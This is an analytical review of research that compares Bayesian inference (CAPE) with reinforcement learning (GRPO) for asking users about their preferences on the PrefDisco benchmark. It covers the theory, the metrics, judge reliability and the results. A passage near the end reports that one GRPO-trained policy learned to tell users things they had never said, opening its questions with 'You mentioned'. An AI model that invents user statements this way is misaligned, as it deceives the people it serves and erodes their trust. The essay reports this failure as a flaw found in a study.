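Bose and colleagues also attribute the exponential to terminal feedback. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from total rewards is no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data adequately cover the situations that the candidate policies would reach. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals, then passes these rewards to any algorithm that needs them. Similarly, someone with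 enough supermarket receipts showing the items bought and the total paid can work out the price of each item.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out exactly how much data is needed to learn from a fixed dataset. For a task with H steps, learning from only the total reward of each attempt takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² when every step is rewarded separately. The proof applies to long tasks, but if the same ratio held for a conversation with five questions, learning from one final score would take about five times as many attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a polynomial bound on the data needed by learners that collect their own, as GRPO does.

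All three results include a factor for how well the data cover the relevant situations, and it can be very large. If each situation is a complete history and the training data come from random questions, any particular sequence of five questions appears once in 1,860,480 conversations on average. The coverage factor can then reach 1,860,480, so the number Bose and colleagues calculated does matter for a learner that treats every history separately. But the same factor would apply if every question had its own reward, because it reflects the difficulty of exploring unrelated histories, not the difficulty of credit assignment.

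These results also assume that the total is a sum of separate rewards. Ren and Xie showed that if an attempt instead scores 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, the number of attempts needed can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. To get within an eighth of the best possible score, their bound requires more than 268 million attempts for 30 steps and more than eight for five steps. Exponential growth in T therefore does not imply a large number when T is five, unless the base is also large, as in (CV)^T.

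PrefAlign gives partial credit, so an answer that matches one of three preferences scores higher than an answer that matches none. The score is not a simple sum over questions, however, since two questions may reveal much the same thing. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which learning from final scores takes more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward function. Whether learning from a final score needs much more data therefore depends on the form of the score, and nobody has proved a bound for PrefAlign.

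### Complete labels and final scores

CAPE's main advantage may be its richer labels. GRPO gets information about each profile only through the replies and the judge's score. Bose and colleagues say that both methods receive the same amount of supervision, organized differently, because both use complete profiles, but they acknowledge that their experiment compares "two supervision structures".

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, studied reinforcement learning with richer labels. Their learner acts on incomplete information but sees the hidden states after each training attempt. A robot, for example, can train in a simulator that records the exact position of every object and later work with only a camera. For X hidden states, Y possible observations, A actions and H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of

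(X·Y·H⁵ + X·A·H⁴)/ε²

attempts. Without the hidden states, some problems of this kind require a number of attempts that is exponential in H. Revealing the labels is enough to remove this exponential, and the learner is still doing reinforcement learning.

A training program with simulated users could reveal the labels too, because it has every user's profile. But Lee and colleagues' bound would not help much if each of the 470 billion possible profiles counted as a hidden state, so the learner would also need to assume some structure, such as the small number of user types in CAPE's mixture model.

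A Bayesian method can also lose its labels. If each person in the training data had answered only five questions, the belief model would have to infer the user types from fragments of profiles. This resembles the problem that Kwon and colleagues studied, where an exponential term remains. The two choices, of method and of training data, give four combinations:

| Training data | Model of the user | Learned questioning policy |
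|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles | CAPE | Reinforcement learning that also uses the profile labels |
| Five replies and a final score per user | Belief model fitted to partial profiles | GRPO |

Bose and colleagues' theoretical argument, like their experiment, compares opposite corners of this table, so it cannot show that Bayesian inference needs less data than reinforcement learning when both have the same labels.

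### What a fair theorem would compare

To prove that one method needs more data than another, it is enough to show that the minimum for the first exceeds the maximum for the second. The argument by Bose and colleagues has this form, but the minimum for reinforcement learning is heuristic. They do not define f precisely or derive it for the questioning problem. Also, ε is the shortfall in the policy's score in the formula for reinforcement learning, but the error in the estimated probabilities in the formula for the mixture model. Small errors in those probabilities can accumulate as the system updates on each reply, so a guarantee about the final answer might still depend on T.

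A final score contains less information than a full set of labels, and it is an especially inefficient way to learn which question should follow which reply. Final scores can still reveal whether a single question helps on average. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that asking about vocabulary raises the average score by 0.2. If the policy asks five random questions out of 20, a quarter of conversations include the vocabulary question. After 400 conversations, the difference in average score between those with and without it has a standard error of about 0.06, so the benefit is clear.

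Learning when to ask about reassurance takes much longer. To find out whether this is a good question for users who want plain vocabulary, the algorithm needs conversations in which the policy asked about vocabulary, got that reply and later asked about reassurance. If all six replies are equally common, this happens in one conversation out of 228, so collecting 100 examples takes about 22,800 conversations. A good fixed list is therefore much easier to learn than good follow-up questions, which fits the GRPO policy's tendency to ask everyone the same questions. Rewards after every question would reduce the noise, but the algorithm would still need examples of each follow-up.

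A fair theorem would compare both methods on the same data, either complete profiles or short conversations with final scores, and under the same assumptions about how preferences are related. It would measure success by how far each method's final answers fall short of those from the best T-question policy. It would also count people separately from simulated conversations. Bose and colleagues count every question to a simulated user as a user interaction, but a simulator can reuse one person's complete profile in any number of conversations without asking that person anything more.

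Under those conditions, reinforcement learning might need only modestly more people than Bayesian methods. If users come in K types, the best questioning policy depends only on the roughly K·C·V probabilities that describe those types. Ng and Jordan's result suggests that if the search covers only policies determined by such probabilities, the number of profiles needed would grow with the complexity of that smaller set of policies, not with the number of histories. Reinforcement learning could still need far more computation, because GRPO improves its policy through small, noisy updates and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

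## How alignment with a user and the cost of asking are measured

Bose and colleagues trained and tested both CAPE and their GRPO policy on data from PrefDisco, a benchmark that Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The comparison between the two methods therefore depends on how PrefDisco defines what a user wants and how it grades answers. Language models do almost all of this defining and grading. They write the users' profiles, play the users and score the answers.

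### How PrefDisco works

PrefDisco turns existing tests into conversations. Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten tests, which cover mathematics, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge, common sense and social situations. Every problem has a correct answer, so the benchmark can also measure whether adapting an answer to the user makes it wrong.

The users come from 100 personas. Each has an age, a job, hobbies, areas of expertise and personality traits, which Li and colleagues based on a public collection of items for personality tests. They paired every problem with ten personas, giving 1,000 scenarios per test and 10,000 in total. For each pairing, language models build the profile in three steps:

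1. Propose criteria. Two or three concern skills that the problem requires, such as comfort with algebra, and the rest concern the persona's tastes.
2. Set the level the persona wants on each criterion and rate its importance from 1 to 5. Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings gives the weights.
3. Write a rubric for each criterion, describing what an answer would have to look like to earn a low, middle or high score from this user.

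One persona is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a problem about percentages of students at a party. Her profile has 23 criteria. Eight of them, including detailed explanation and visual learning, have the top importance rating and a weight of 0.054 each.

Li and colleagues call such profiles sparse because only some of all possible criteria apply to a given task. But all 23 of Lan's criteria have some weight. Almost any question about preferences would concern something she wants, but five questions about her most important criteria would cover only 27% of their total weight. In Bose and colleagues' reduced version of the data, users care about only two to four criteria, and the difficulty is finding them.

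A language model then plays the persona. Its prompt describes a "passive and economical" user, who gives the smallest fact that answers the question, never volunteers anything and states a preference only when asked directly. With a talkative user, the model being tested could score well without asking good questions. The passive user prevents this, but it also leaves out people who explain themselves unprompted.

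The tested model faces each problem under three conditions. In the *baseline* condition, it receives only the problem. In the *discovery* condition, it can ask the user questions for up to five turns before answering. In the *oracle* condition, it receives the persona and the full profile at the start.

### From rubric scores to percent of oracle

GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. It grades the answer on one criterion at a time, using the rubric, the level the user wants and the reason that level suits them. A high grade means that the answer hits the wanted level, so a very technical answer scores badly with a user who wants plain words. PrefAlign is the weighted average of these grades:

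PrefAlign(r, P) = Σ_j w_j · g_j(r, v_j),

where r is the answer, P is the profile, w_j is the weight of criterion j, v_j is the level the user wants on it and g_j is the judge's grade. PrefDisco's rubrics run from 1 to 5. The judge in Bose and colleagues' experiments can also give a 0 when an answer does not address a criterion at all.

Raw scores are hard to compare across problems, since a generic answer may already suit one user and not another. Percent of oracle corrects for this:

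percent of oracle = 100 × (S_method − S_generic) / (S_oracle − S_generic).

Here S_generic is the score of an answer written without information about the user, and S_oracle is the score of one written with the full profile. The table applies the formula to two of Li and colleagues' worked examples. In the second, Tomoko Nakamura, a 27-year-old quality inspector from Osaka, asks how to describe someone who retook a test.

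| | Lan (mathematics) | Tomoko (social reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.82 | 3.71 |
| Discovery | 2.56 | 3.24 |
| Oracle | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Percent of oracle | −21 | −188 |

For Lan, the calculation is (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82) = −0.26 / 1.24, or −21%. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked her whether she wanted a step-by-step solution and used its other question to confirm the percentages in the problem. Its final answer scored lower than the generic one because it was a little less detailed and gave her less chance to try things herself.

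Tomoko's discovery answer lost 0.47 points, less than twice as much as Lan's, but her percentage is nine times as bad because her *oracle gap*, the difference between the oracle and generic scores, is only 0.25. Dividing by a small gap magnifies score differences, including those caused by the judge's mistakes. An error of 0.1 in the discovery score moves Lan's result by 8 percentage points and Tomoko's by 40. If the gap is zero, the percentage is undefined, and if the oracle answer scores below the generic one, a better discovery answer gets a worse percentage.

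This problem also affects averages, and the result depends on how they are calculated. The mean of the two percentages in the table is −104%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives −0.73 / 1.49, or −49%. This second method prevents a few conversations with tiny gaps from dominating the result. Li and colleagues define the percentage for a single response, and their description of the averages fits either method.

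A score of 100 means that an answer did as well as the oracle answer, which may itself be imperfect. Lan's oracle answer earned 4.06 out of 5. It also greeted her by name in Vietnamese and explained the problem through her flower shop, using facts that a question about preferences might never bring out. A system that knows what people usually want can score above 0 without asking anything, so a comparison needs the population average as a baseline to show whether the questions helped.

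Li and colleagues measure each model against its own oracle answer, the one it gives with the user's full profile. Suppose two models both score 3.0 without information about the user. The first scores 3.4 after asking questions and 3.5 with the full profile, so it achieves 80% of the possible gain. The second scores 4.0 and 4.5, so it achieves 67%. Users would be better off with the second model, which has the lower percentage because it makes better use of a full profile. Bose and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4.1 write every answer, so all their methods have the same score without user information and the same score with the full profile.

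### Measuring the cost of asking

*Query efficiency* is the number of questions a method needs to reach a given level of alignment. If one method reaches 70% of oracle after two questions and another after six, the first is three times as efficient at that level. The ratio can be quite different at 50% or 80%. If the slower method never reaches the target, researchers can report only a minimum for the ratio, which depends on how many questions they allowed.

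Counting questions also treats them all as equally burdensome. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 takes less effort than explaining how one likes to learn, and some questions are intrusive. *ActiveWebPref*, a benchmark from *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), gives each attribute of a simulated user its own asking cost between 0 and 1, which applies even when the user refuses to answer. Each user comes with 20 future tasks, and the benchmark specifies exactly how much knowing each hidden preference would have helped. If a preference is worth 0.03 on each task, the total benefit is 0.6, so a question that costs 0.4 is worth asking, but it would be a waste if the user never came back. PrefDisco's fixed limit does not account for whether the user will return.

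A question can also come at the wrong time. In the benchmark from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the system must act on a preference once the user has settled it. If the user has signaled doubt, acting on the preference is an error, and the system should ask, confirm or offer several options instead.

*Adaptivity* measures whether the user's replies affect the questions. Take two users with the same history H_{t−1} who receive the same question a_t and give different replies. Adaptivity is the probability that their next questions differ:

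P(a_{t+1}^(1) ≠ a_{t+1}^(2) | H_{t−1}, a_t, v_t^(1) ≠ v_t^(2)).

The superscripts stand for the two users. A system that scores zero can still suit its users if most of them want similar things and a fixed list of questions covers those. A high score can also be meaningless, because random choices raise it. A system that ignores every reply and picks at random from 15 criteria would score 93% after the first question, since two random picks from the remaining 14 match only one time in 14. Randomness can also raise the score of any rule with a random component, including the softmax rules that Bose and colleagues used on two of their four sets of tasks. To correct for this, researchers could measure how often the next question changes when two users give the *same* reply, and compare that rate with the score.

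### What happened when 21 models asked questions

Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on all ten tests. In 61 of the 210 model-test combinations (29.0%), answers matched users' preferences less well when the model asked questions first than when it didn't. In an earlier workshop version of the study, with 22 models, the share was 42.6%, so the figure is sensitive to the details of the experiment.

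The average over all 210 combinations is about 7% of oracle, so asking helped slightly overall, but far less than a full profile would have. Results ranged from −50%, for OpenAI's o3 on LogiQA, a logic test, to 40%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Sixteen of the 61 negative results are within five points of zero, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so some may be noise. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, improved on all ten tests.

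The models asked an average of about one and a half questions (Li and colleagues give 1.42 in one place and 1.48 in another). This is close to what the discovery prompt called for, which was to start with "one or two clarifying questions" and avoid interrogating the user. Li and colleagues treat the low number as a failure to ask enough, but it is weak evidence of how many questions the models would ask under other instructions.

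Models that asked more questions tended to align better with the user (r = 0.445), and the number of questions accounts for about a fifth of the variation in alignment (r² ≈ 0.20). Each extra question was associated with about four times as much benefit for Gemini models as for Claude models. The correlation alone does not show that more questions cause better answers, since a model that asks more may also be better at using the replies.

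In a more direct test, Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Alignment stayed above the generic level on common sense and social reasoning, but more questions made it worse on mathematics and materials science. Asking more questions therefore does not help if the model asks poor ones or misuses the replies.

Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% in the baseline condition to 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the discovery condition. Two thirds of the total drop occurred in the oracle condition, where the models asked no questions, so most of the loss comes from adapting the answer. Accuracy fell most on AIME, by 12.1%, but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has limited models to a narrow set of solution methods, which fail when a user needs a different approach.

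The prompts may be a simpler explanation. In the discovery and oracle conditions, but not in the baseline, Li and colleagues told the model that its answer would be evaluated on alignment with the user's preferences and that this was its "primary goal". In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro helped a user who likes to work at his own pace with a problem about number bases. Its oracle answer earned a PrefAlign score of 4.21 but counted as incorrect because it left the last calculations for him to finish. An instruction to put correctness first might have avoided some of the loss in accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

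All 21 models date from 2024 and 2025. No PrefDisco scores for 2026 models appear to be public, so these failure rates may not describe current assistants. The closest recent work, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), tests a different skill, because each of its 1,000 test cases supplies a user profile that the assistant would otherwise have to ask for. The cases were built from conversations in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had given negative feedback. Excessive length, misread intentions and incomplete work account for 63.8% of the failures and factual errors for only 6.8%, which suggests that presentation matters to real users.

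### How well people's judgments support the benchmark

Li and colleagues had three computer science graduate students check which criteria were relevant to which tasks. For each of 20 problems, the students answered yes or no for ten criteria that the benchmark's algorithm had labeled relevant and ten that it had labeled irrelevant. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.463 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which is reasonable for such a subjective question. With three people and two possible labels, this kappa means that all three agreed on at least 60% of the criteria.

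According to the appendix, the students matched their own majority vote 61.5% of the time on average. That average cannot be below 66.7%, because at least two of three people are always in the majority. The figure may instead be how often the algorithm's labels matched the majority. If so, the algorithm was not much better at choosing relevant criteria than a coin flip, which would be right half the time.

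The human annotation that Li and colleagues describe for PrefDisco covers only whether criteria are relevant. It does not test whether a person like Lan would want what her profile lists, whether people would reply as the simulated users do, or whether they would grade answers as GPT-4.1 does. Bose and colleagues, however, write that PrefDisco's human evaluation also confirms that its simulated users and its judge are reliable.

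The worked examples give reason for caution about the simulated users. Dmitri's profile rates detailed explanation among his most important preferences. Yet when Gemini 1.5 Pro asked in the discovery condition whether he wanted a quick solution or the underlying concepts, the simulated Dmitri replied, "Quick solution." The model then invented five extra solutions and gave a total of 4131 instead of 371. Its alignment score fell to −40% of oracle, partly because it had followed Dmitri's reply.

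In Tomoko's conversation, the model asked what kind of test the person in the problem had taken, and the simulated user said it was a math test, which the problem does not mention. The model then chose option C. Li and colleagues mark this as correct but list B as the right answer. This inconsistency also raises doubts about the accuracy figures.

Bose and colleagues give their simulated users an explicit list of preferences and forbid them to make up others, which should reduce contradictions. A different problem arose when they trained a questioning policy with simulated users who elaborated on their replies. The policy learned to open questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. A real person would probably have objected, but the simulated users played along, so the training never discouraged this.

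The judge, GPT-4.1, is also inconsistent. Lan's generic answer and her discovery answer solve the party problem with the same algebra, and neither refers to her life or work. On real-world connection, GPT-4.1 gave the generic answer a 1 but the discovery answer a 3, on the grounds that a party is loosely related to planning events. The same thing happened with practical application. If the generic answer had also received a 3 on both criteria, its PrefAlign score would have been 3.00, and the result for Lan would have been −41% of oracle instead of −21%.

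### When the same models write, play and grade

Random errors like these tend to cancel out over 10,000 scenarios, but errors that the language models share do not. Li and colleagues relied less on any one model by randomly choosing GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 each time they generated part of the benchmark. They also tested these three models, among others, and used GPT-4.1 to grade every answer.

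Simple favoritism is probably not the main danger. If GPT-4.1 gave its own writing an extra 0.2 points in all three conditions, the bonus would cancel out when the formula subtracts one score from another. The three models that helped build the benchmark had no visible advantage, averaging −6%, −1% and 0% of oracle against an overall average of 7%.

Shared assumptions about people are a more serious problem. Lan's profile includes a strong preference for gardening analogies, which a language model inferred from her job and hobbies. In the oracle condition, the tested model compared students to flowers in a bouquet, and the judge praised the comparison under several criteria. These steps are consistent with one another, but no 70-year-old flower arranger ever said that she wanted mathematics explained through flowers. If she would find it patronizing, the benchmark rewards the wrong answer,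 and adding more scenarios would make the result more precise without correcting it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* uses a jury of several models to label conversations, but a jury helps only when the models make different mistakes.

The judge may also reward answers for mentioning preferences instead of meeting them. Tomoko's oracle answer openly cites her profile, including the rating for precise definitions, and GPT-4.1 gave it full marks on that criterion, though most readers would find such an answer strange.

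Comparing the judge and the simulated users with real people would expose errors of this kind. Hong and colleagues made such comparisons using two tests built from real users' feedback and behavior, one for models that grade answers and one for models that play users. They also cite their earlier benchmark, which found that leading language models systematically overestimate how good an interaction was, while a model trained on users' feedback predicts satisfaction more reliably.

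The same judge grades CAPE and GRPO, so being equally generous to both would not change which one wins. The correlations between preferences are a greater concern, because CAPE depends on them. PrefDisco generates its profiles by prompting a language model to keep each persona's preferences consistent with earlier ones, and the model fills in the rest with what it predicts such a person would like. These profiles may be more predictable than those of real people. If so, CAPE would perform better in simulation than with real users. The GRPO policy's performance would drop less, because it is instructed to report only preferences that the conversation gave evidence for.

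## The direct comparison of Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with their GRPO policy on four of PrefDisco's ten tests. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and AIME contains competition mathematics problems. SocialIQA has questions about what people in short everyday scenes will do or feel, and CommonsenseQA has questions such as why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE's answers matched the simulated users' preferences better on all four tests, by an average of 12 points out of 100. More than half of that lead comes from the GRPO policy doing worse than the population average, a baseline that involves no questions to the user.

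### How the experiment worked

Bose and colleagues removed every criterion that appeared in 10% or more of the tasks or that fewer than three users cared about. They trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the rest. They report 50 simulated users per problem, while the published PrefDisco has ten, so their data are not just a filtered copy of the public benchmark.

After training, every question-asking method asks a passive simulated user five questions and then predicts the user's profile. GPT-4.1 writes and grades all the answers, so differences in score should come from the predicted profiles.

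Besides CAPE, three methods ask questions, and all three start from Llama 3.1 8B. The "prompting" condition instructs the model to ask informative questions, without further training. CollabLLM is a version trained for multi-turn conversation in general. The GRPO policy was trained on the task itself for 20 passes over the data, with 64 conversations per update, and Bose and colleagues kept the version that scored best on validation data. Its training therefore used the same score as the test, whereas CAPE learned from profile labels and used the judge's score only to select its question rule. The language models also receive a written description of each criterion, which CAPE's regression does not use.

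### How well the answers matched

The table shows the results as percent of oracle, where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with the user's true profile. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Test | Prompting | CollabLLM | Population average | GRPO | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 22.3 ± 2.1 | 20.3 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 1.4 | 71.4 ± 2.8 | 77.4 ± 1.2 |
| AIME | 29.1 ± 2.3 | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 74.3 ± 1.8 | 76.2 ± 2.4 | 80.1 ± 1.4 |
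| SocialIQA | 31.4 ± 2.2 | 24.8 ± 1.0 | 82.1 ± 1.2 | 71.3 ± 3.1 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.2 ± 1.9 | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 55.2 ± 2.9 | 78.2 ± 1.1 |
| Mean | 25.3 | 22.9 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the policy's mean from 25.3 to 68.5, but the population average, which uses no questions, reached 75.5. The GRPO policy beat the population average only on AIME, by 1.9 points, and lost by 1.8 on MedQA, 10.8 on SocialIQA and 17.2 on CommonsenseQA.

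CAPE beat the population average, a baseline that asks no questions, by 4.2 to 5.8 points. These gains are around three times the standard deviations, so they are unlikely to be noise. GRPO scored below this baseline, which accounts for 7 points of CAPE's 12-point lead over GRPO. The other 5 or so points are what CAPE gained by asking questions. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO's shortfall accounts for 17 points of CAPE's 23-point lead.

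The benefit of asking questions is small on the judge's scale. CAPE's MedQA answers average 4.44 out of 5. The oracle answers can't average more than 5, so they average at most about 2.5 points more than generic answers. Asking five questions therefore improves on the population average by at most 0.1 points. A user might not notice that difference, although an average can hide larger benefits for users with unusual preferences.

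The standard deviations give little information about how reliable reinforcement learning is. Bose and colleagues describe them as the variation over 20 trials and, for GRPO, also mention the variation over the last four saved versions of the policy. Versions from one training run are affected by the same chance events, so a second run could differ by more than the table suggests.

### Why asking nothing scores so well

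The simulated users tend to want high levels of most criteria. In the example profiles that Li and colleagues published, Le Thi Lan wants a 4 or 5 on the five-point scale for 19 of 23 criteria, and Lila Ramirez does for 17 of 25. A system that guessed 4 for every criterion would rarely be far off for either of them. These profiles are unfiltered, but if the filtered ones have the same tendency, the average is already a good guess.

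The scoring also favors guessing a user's preference on every criterion. PrefAlign counts only the criteria that a user cares about, so an answer for someone who wants plain vocabulary and reassurance is not directly penalized for also including analogies, citations and a story, though a person might find it long and cluttered. This scoring benefits both the population average and CAPE, which give the solver a level for every criterion they cover.

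The language models' prompt, by contrast, tells them to include only preferences "you have evidence for from the conversation". If three criteria out of 25 matter to a user and the questions uncover only one, a model that follows this instruction leaves out the other two. That may explain much of the 50-point difference between prompting and the population average. GRPO training could reward the policy for ignoring the instruction and adding typical preferences, and the large rise in its score suggests this happened to some extent.

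One could test this explanation by letting the GRPO policy finish its questions, then filling in the average level for every criterion the user did not mention. If the policy's own guesses are worse than the averages, this would raise its score to about that of the population average, or slightly above, and reduce CAPE's lead from 12 points to around 5. Bose and colleagues did not report such a test.

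### How many questions each method needed

Bose and colleagues compared speed by counting how many questions the GRPO policy needs to match the alignment CAPE reaches after one to five questions. The GRPO policy needs 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE on AIME and seven times as many on MedQA. On SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, the GRPO policy still has not matched, after 15 questions, the alignment CAPE reaches after one, so Bose and colleagues report a ratio of more than 15.

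These ratios include a large head start for CAPE, which starts with information about the average user. On three of the four tests, the population average scores higher with no questions than the GRPO policy does after five, so even a system that asked nothing would count as more efficient than GRPO. The ratio of 2.5 on AIME comes closest to measuring how fast each method learns about an individual, but the head start matters there too, because GRPO's score after five questions is only 1.9 points above the population average's score with none.

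Another difficulty is that the policy's standard conversation has five questions. A policy trained only at that length may make poor use of ten more, so its score after 15 questions may not match that of a policy trained for 15.

Bose and colleagues have changed their headline claim about efficiency since February. In the earlier version on the ICLR 2026 site, they called the method Pep and said that it needs "3-5× fewer interactions" than reinforcement learning. On the ICML 2026 page, they call it CAPE but give the same range. In the November version, they changed the range to "2.5x to over 15x". None of the ratios for the separate tests lies between 3 and 5, so the new range describes the results better. The mean alignment scores, 80.8% and 68.5%, are the same in all three places, which suggests that the experiment did not change.

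The November version also revised the belief model's size from about 10,000 parameters to about 12,000. More usefully, it added sample conversations from the trained policies and a discussion of how to test reinforcement learning more cleanly.

### One list of questions for everyone

The table gives each method's adaptivity, the percentage of cases in which two different replies to a question lead to different next questions.

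| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 17.3 ± 2.1 | 29.1 ± 2.4 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 22.4 ± 2.3 |
| CollabLLM | 28.3 ± 4.2 | 44.3 ± 3.1 | 75.0 ± 12.5 | 37.0 ± 4.8 |
| GRPO | 21.4 ± 3.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 2.9 | 21.6 ± 2.8 |
| CAPE | 49.2 ± 3.1 | 39.4 ± 4.2 | 61.8 ± 3.7 | 43.3 ± 3.4 |

On AIME, the GRPO policy asked every user the same questions in the same order. On MedQA and CommonsenseQA, it adapted its questions about as often as the untrained model did. Reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the questions more responsive to the user.

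Bose and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users who ask why someone might walk to work. User A wants a casual, engaging answer, and user B wants a formal, thorough one. The numbers in the table are the levels the users gave in reply, and a dash means no preference.

| Question | GRPO, both users | A's reply | B's reply | CAPE, user A | CAPE, user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone | 5 | 1 | Conversational tone: 5 | Conversational tone: 1 |
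| 2 | Academic citations | – | – | Humor: 4 | Formal definitions: 5 |
| 3 | Technical terminology | 1 | 3 | Real-world examples: 5 | Structured format: 4 |
| 4 | Abstract principles | – | 2 | Storytelling: 3 | Comprehensive coverage: 5 |
| 5 | Theoretical framework | – | – | Analogies: – | Precise language: 3 |

The two users gave opposite answers to the first question. CAPE then asked A about humor and B about formal definitions, and found all three of each user's preferences. The GRPO policy asked both users about academic citations and went on to find one of A's preferences and none of B's. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often CAPE finds all of a user's preferences.

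In another example, eight users give the GRPO policy the same medical problem, and it asks all of them about hands-on verification steps, storytelling and error prevention, in that order. Bose and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy ignores its users, but it is weaker evidence than the 0% on AIME. A system with no information about its users has no reason to vary its first question, and CAPE also asked A and B the same first question. None of the eight listed profiles includes hands-on verification or storytelling, so all eight users may have said they had no strong preference about either, and identical replies should lead to identical questions. The first reply likely to differ is the one about error prevention, which matters to Tomoko, the quality inspector, but that question is the last one shown. The example does show that the policy can use two of its five questions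 on things none of these users care about.

Bose and colleagues attribute GRPO's uneven results to how much the criteria overlap between samples. The overlap is 5–8% in MedQA and AIME and 3% in the other two tests, and a fixed list of questions works better when the same criteria keep coming up. GRPO's scores fit this explanation, since they are within 2 points of the population average on MedQA and AIME and at least 10 points below it on the other two. Four tests are too few to rule out other causes, though. Bose and colleagues also say that overlap goes with higher adaptivity, but GRPO adapts least on AIME, where overlap is relatively high.

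They also report that more adaptive methods generally align better, but across the 16 pairs of results in the two tables, the correlation between adaptivity and alignment is only 0.05. It rises to 0.22 without GRPO's result on AIME, which they treat as an expected outlier. On SocialIQA, for example, CollabLLM adapts more often than CAPE but reaches only 24.8% of oracle, because it moves between general topics such as the user's background and way of learning instead of asking about specific criteria.

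### What the trained policies asked one user

Bose and colleagues trained three versions of the GRPO policy and tested them on the same case. The task is to identify which statement is true about the disorder of a 12-year-old girl who struggles to make friends and talks at length about penguins. The user is Piotr Nowakowski, a 39-year-old instrument maker from Kraków. His two preferences, both at the highest level, are to have the symptoms grouped into recognizable patterns and to take in the information at his own pace.

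The version in the main comparison sees the list of criteria, and the simulated user replies with a level or "no strong preference". It asked Piotr about hands-on verification, storytelling, error prevention, collaborative problem solving and interactive learning. He had no strong preference on four and answered 5 for error prevention, which is not in his profile. The simulator's instructions forbid made-up preferences but allow a reply based on the persona's background when a question seems related to it, so a simulated user can report preferences that don't count toward the score. Users A and B also gave levels for more than three criteria each. Such replies can mislead both CAPE and GRPO.

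This conversation produced nothing useful about Piotr, yet the same policy averages 71.4% of oracle on MedQA. If many of its conversations are like this one, its questions can't explain the rise from 22.3%. Training probably taught it mainly to write a profile that suits the typical user. That would also explain how it reaches 76.2% on AIME with one fixed list of questions.

A second version had no list of criteria and asked open-ended questions. It began every test conversation by asking how the user would like information presented. It then asked Piotr about real-world examples, technical terminology, how he preferred to learn and how the answer should be organized. These questions were sensible, but they did not uncover either of his preferences.

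The third version, which had the list, learned to claim that users had said things they hadn't while it practiced with more talkative simulated users. All five of its questions to Piotr begin with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned". It said he preferred auditory repetition and knew about complications from blood transfusions, though he had brought up neither. Piotr never objected and replied that he had no strong preference or wasn't sure.

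The training program scored only the final answer, so an invented statement lowered the policy's score only if it made that answer worse. It is unclear whether such statements also helped. In Piotr's case, four of the five questions drew no useful information, so the invention seems to have been harmless in training rather than helpful. With a real person, it could damage trust from the first sentence. A simulator that corrected false statements would at least discourage them during training. This failure does not affect the alignment scores above, because the policy in the main comparison was trained with the passive user.

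### Most of CAPE's gain comes from inference

Bose and colleagues also removed parts of CAPE to see which matter. Without the correlations between preferences, alignment stays close to the population average no matter how many questions CAPE asks. Each reply then corrects the prediction for only one criterion, often one the user does not care about.

With the correlations restored, five adaptively chosen questions close 24% of the gap between the population average and the user's true profile, while five random questions close 21%. Random selection needs a sixth question to match this.

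The difference nearly disappears on the judge's five-point scale. On MedQA, random questions score 4.43 and the selected rule scores 4.44. The difference is also 0.01 on each of the other three tests, while scores vary by 0.01 to 0.04 between trials. On AIME, random questions (4.36) do slightly better than always asking the question with the highest information gain (4.34) or the most uncertain answer (4.33).

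If the shares of 21% and 24% apply to all four tests, CAPE's mean score breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source | Percent of oracle |
|---|---|
| Preferences of the average user, with no questions | 75.5 |
| Inference from the replies to five random questions | +4.6 |
| Choosing the questions | +0.7 |
| CAPE's mean score | 80.8 |

So CAPE's method of selecting questions explains little of its advantage, and its higher adaptivity explains almost none. A system with CAPE's belief model and a random list of questions would still beat the GRPO policy by about 11 points. The experiment supports learning how preferences correlate, but it only weakly supports calculating which question is most informative.

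This result may depend on the number of criteria. CAPE chooses from only 15, so five random questions cover a third of them. Choosing questions well could matter more with hundreds of criteria or with only one or two questions.

### The missing combinations

CAPE and the GRPO policy differ in how they choose questions and how they infer a profile from the replies. Bose and colleagues never combined one method's questions with the other's inference.

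| Source of the questions | Profile from the language model | Profile from the belief model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO policy | 68.5 | Not tested |
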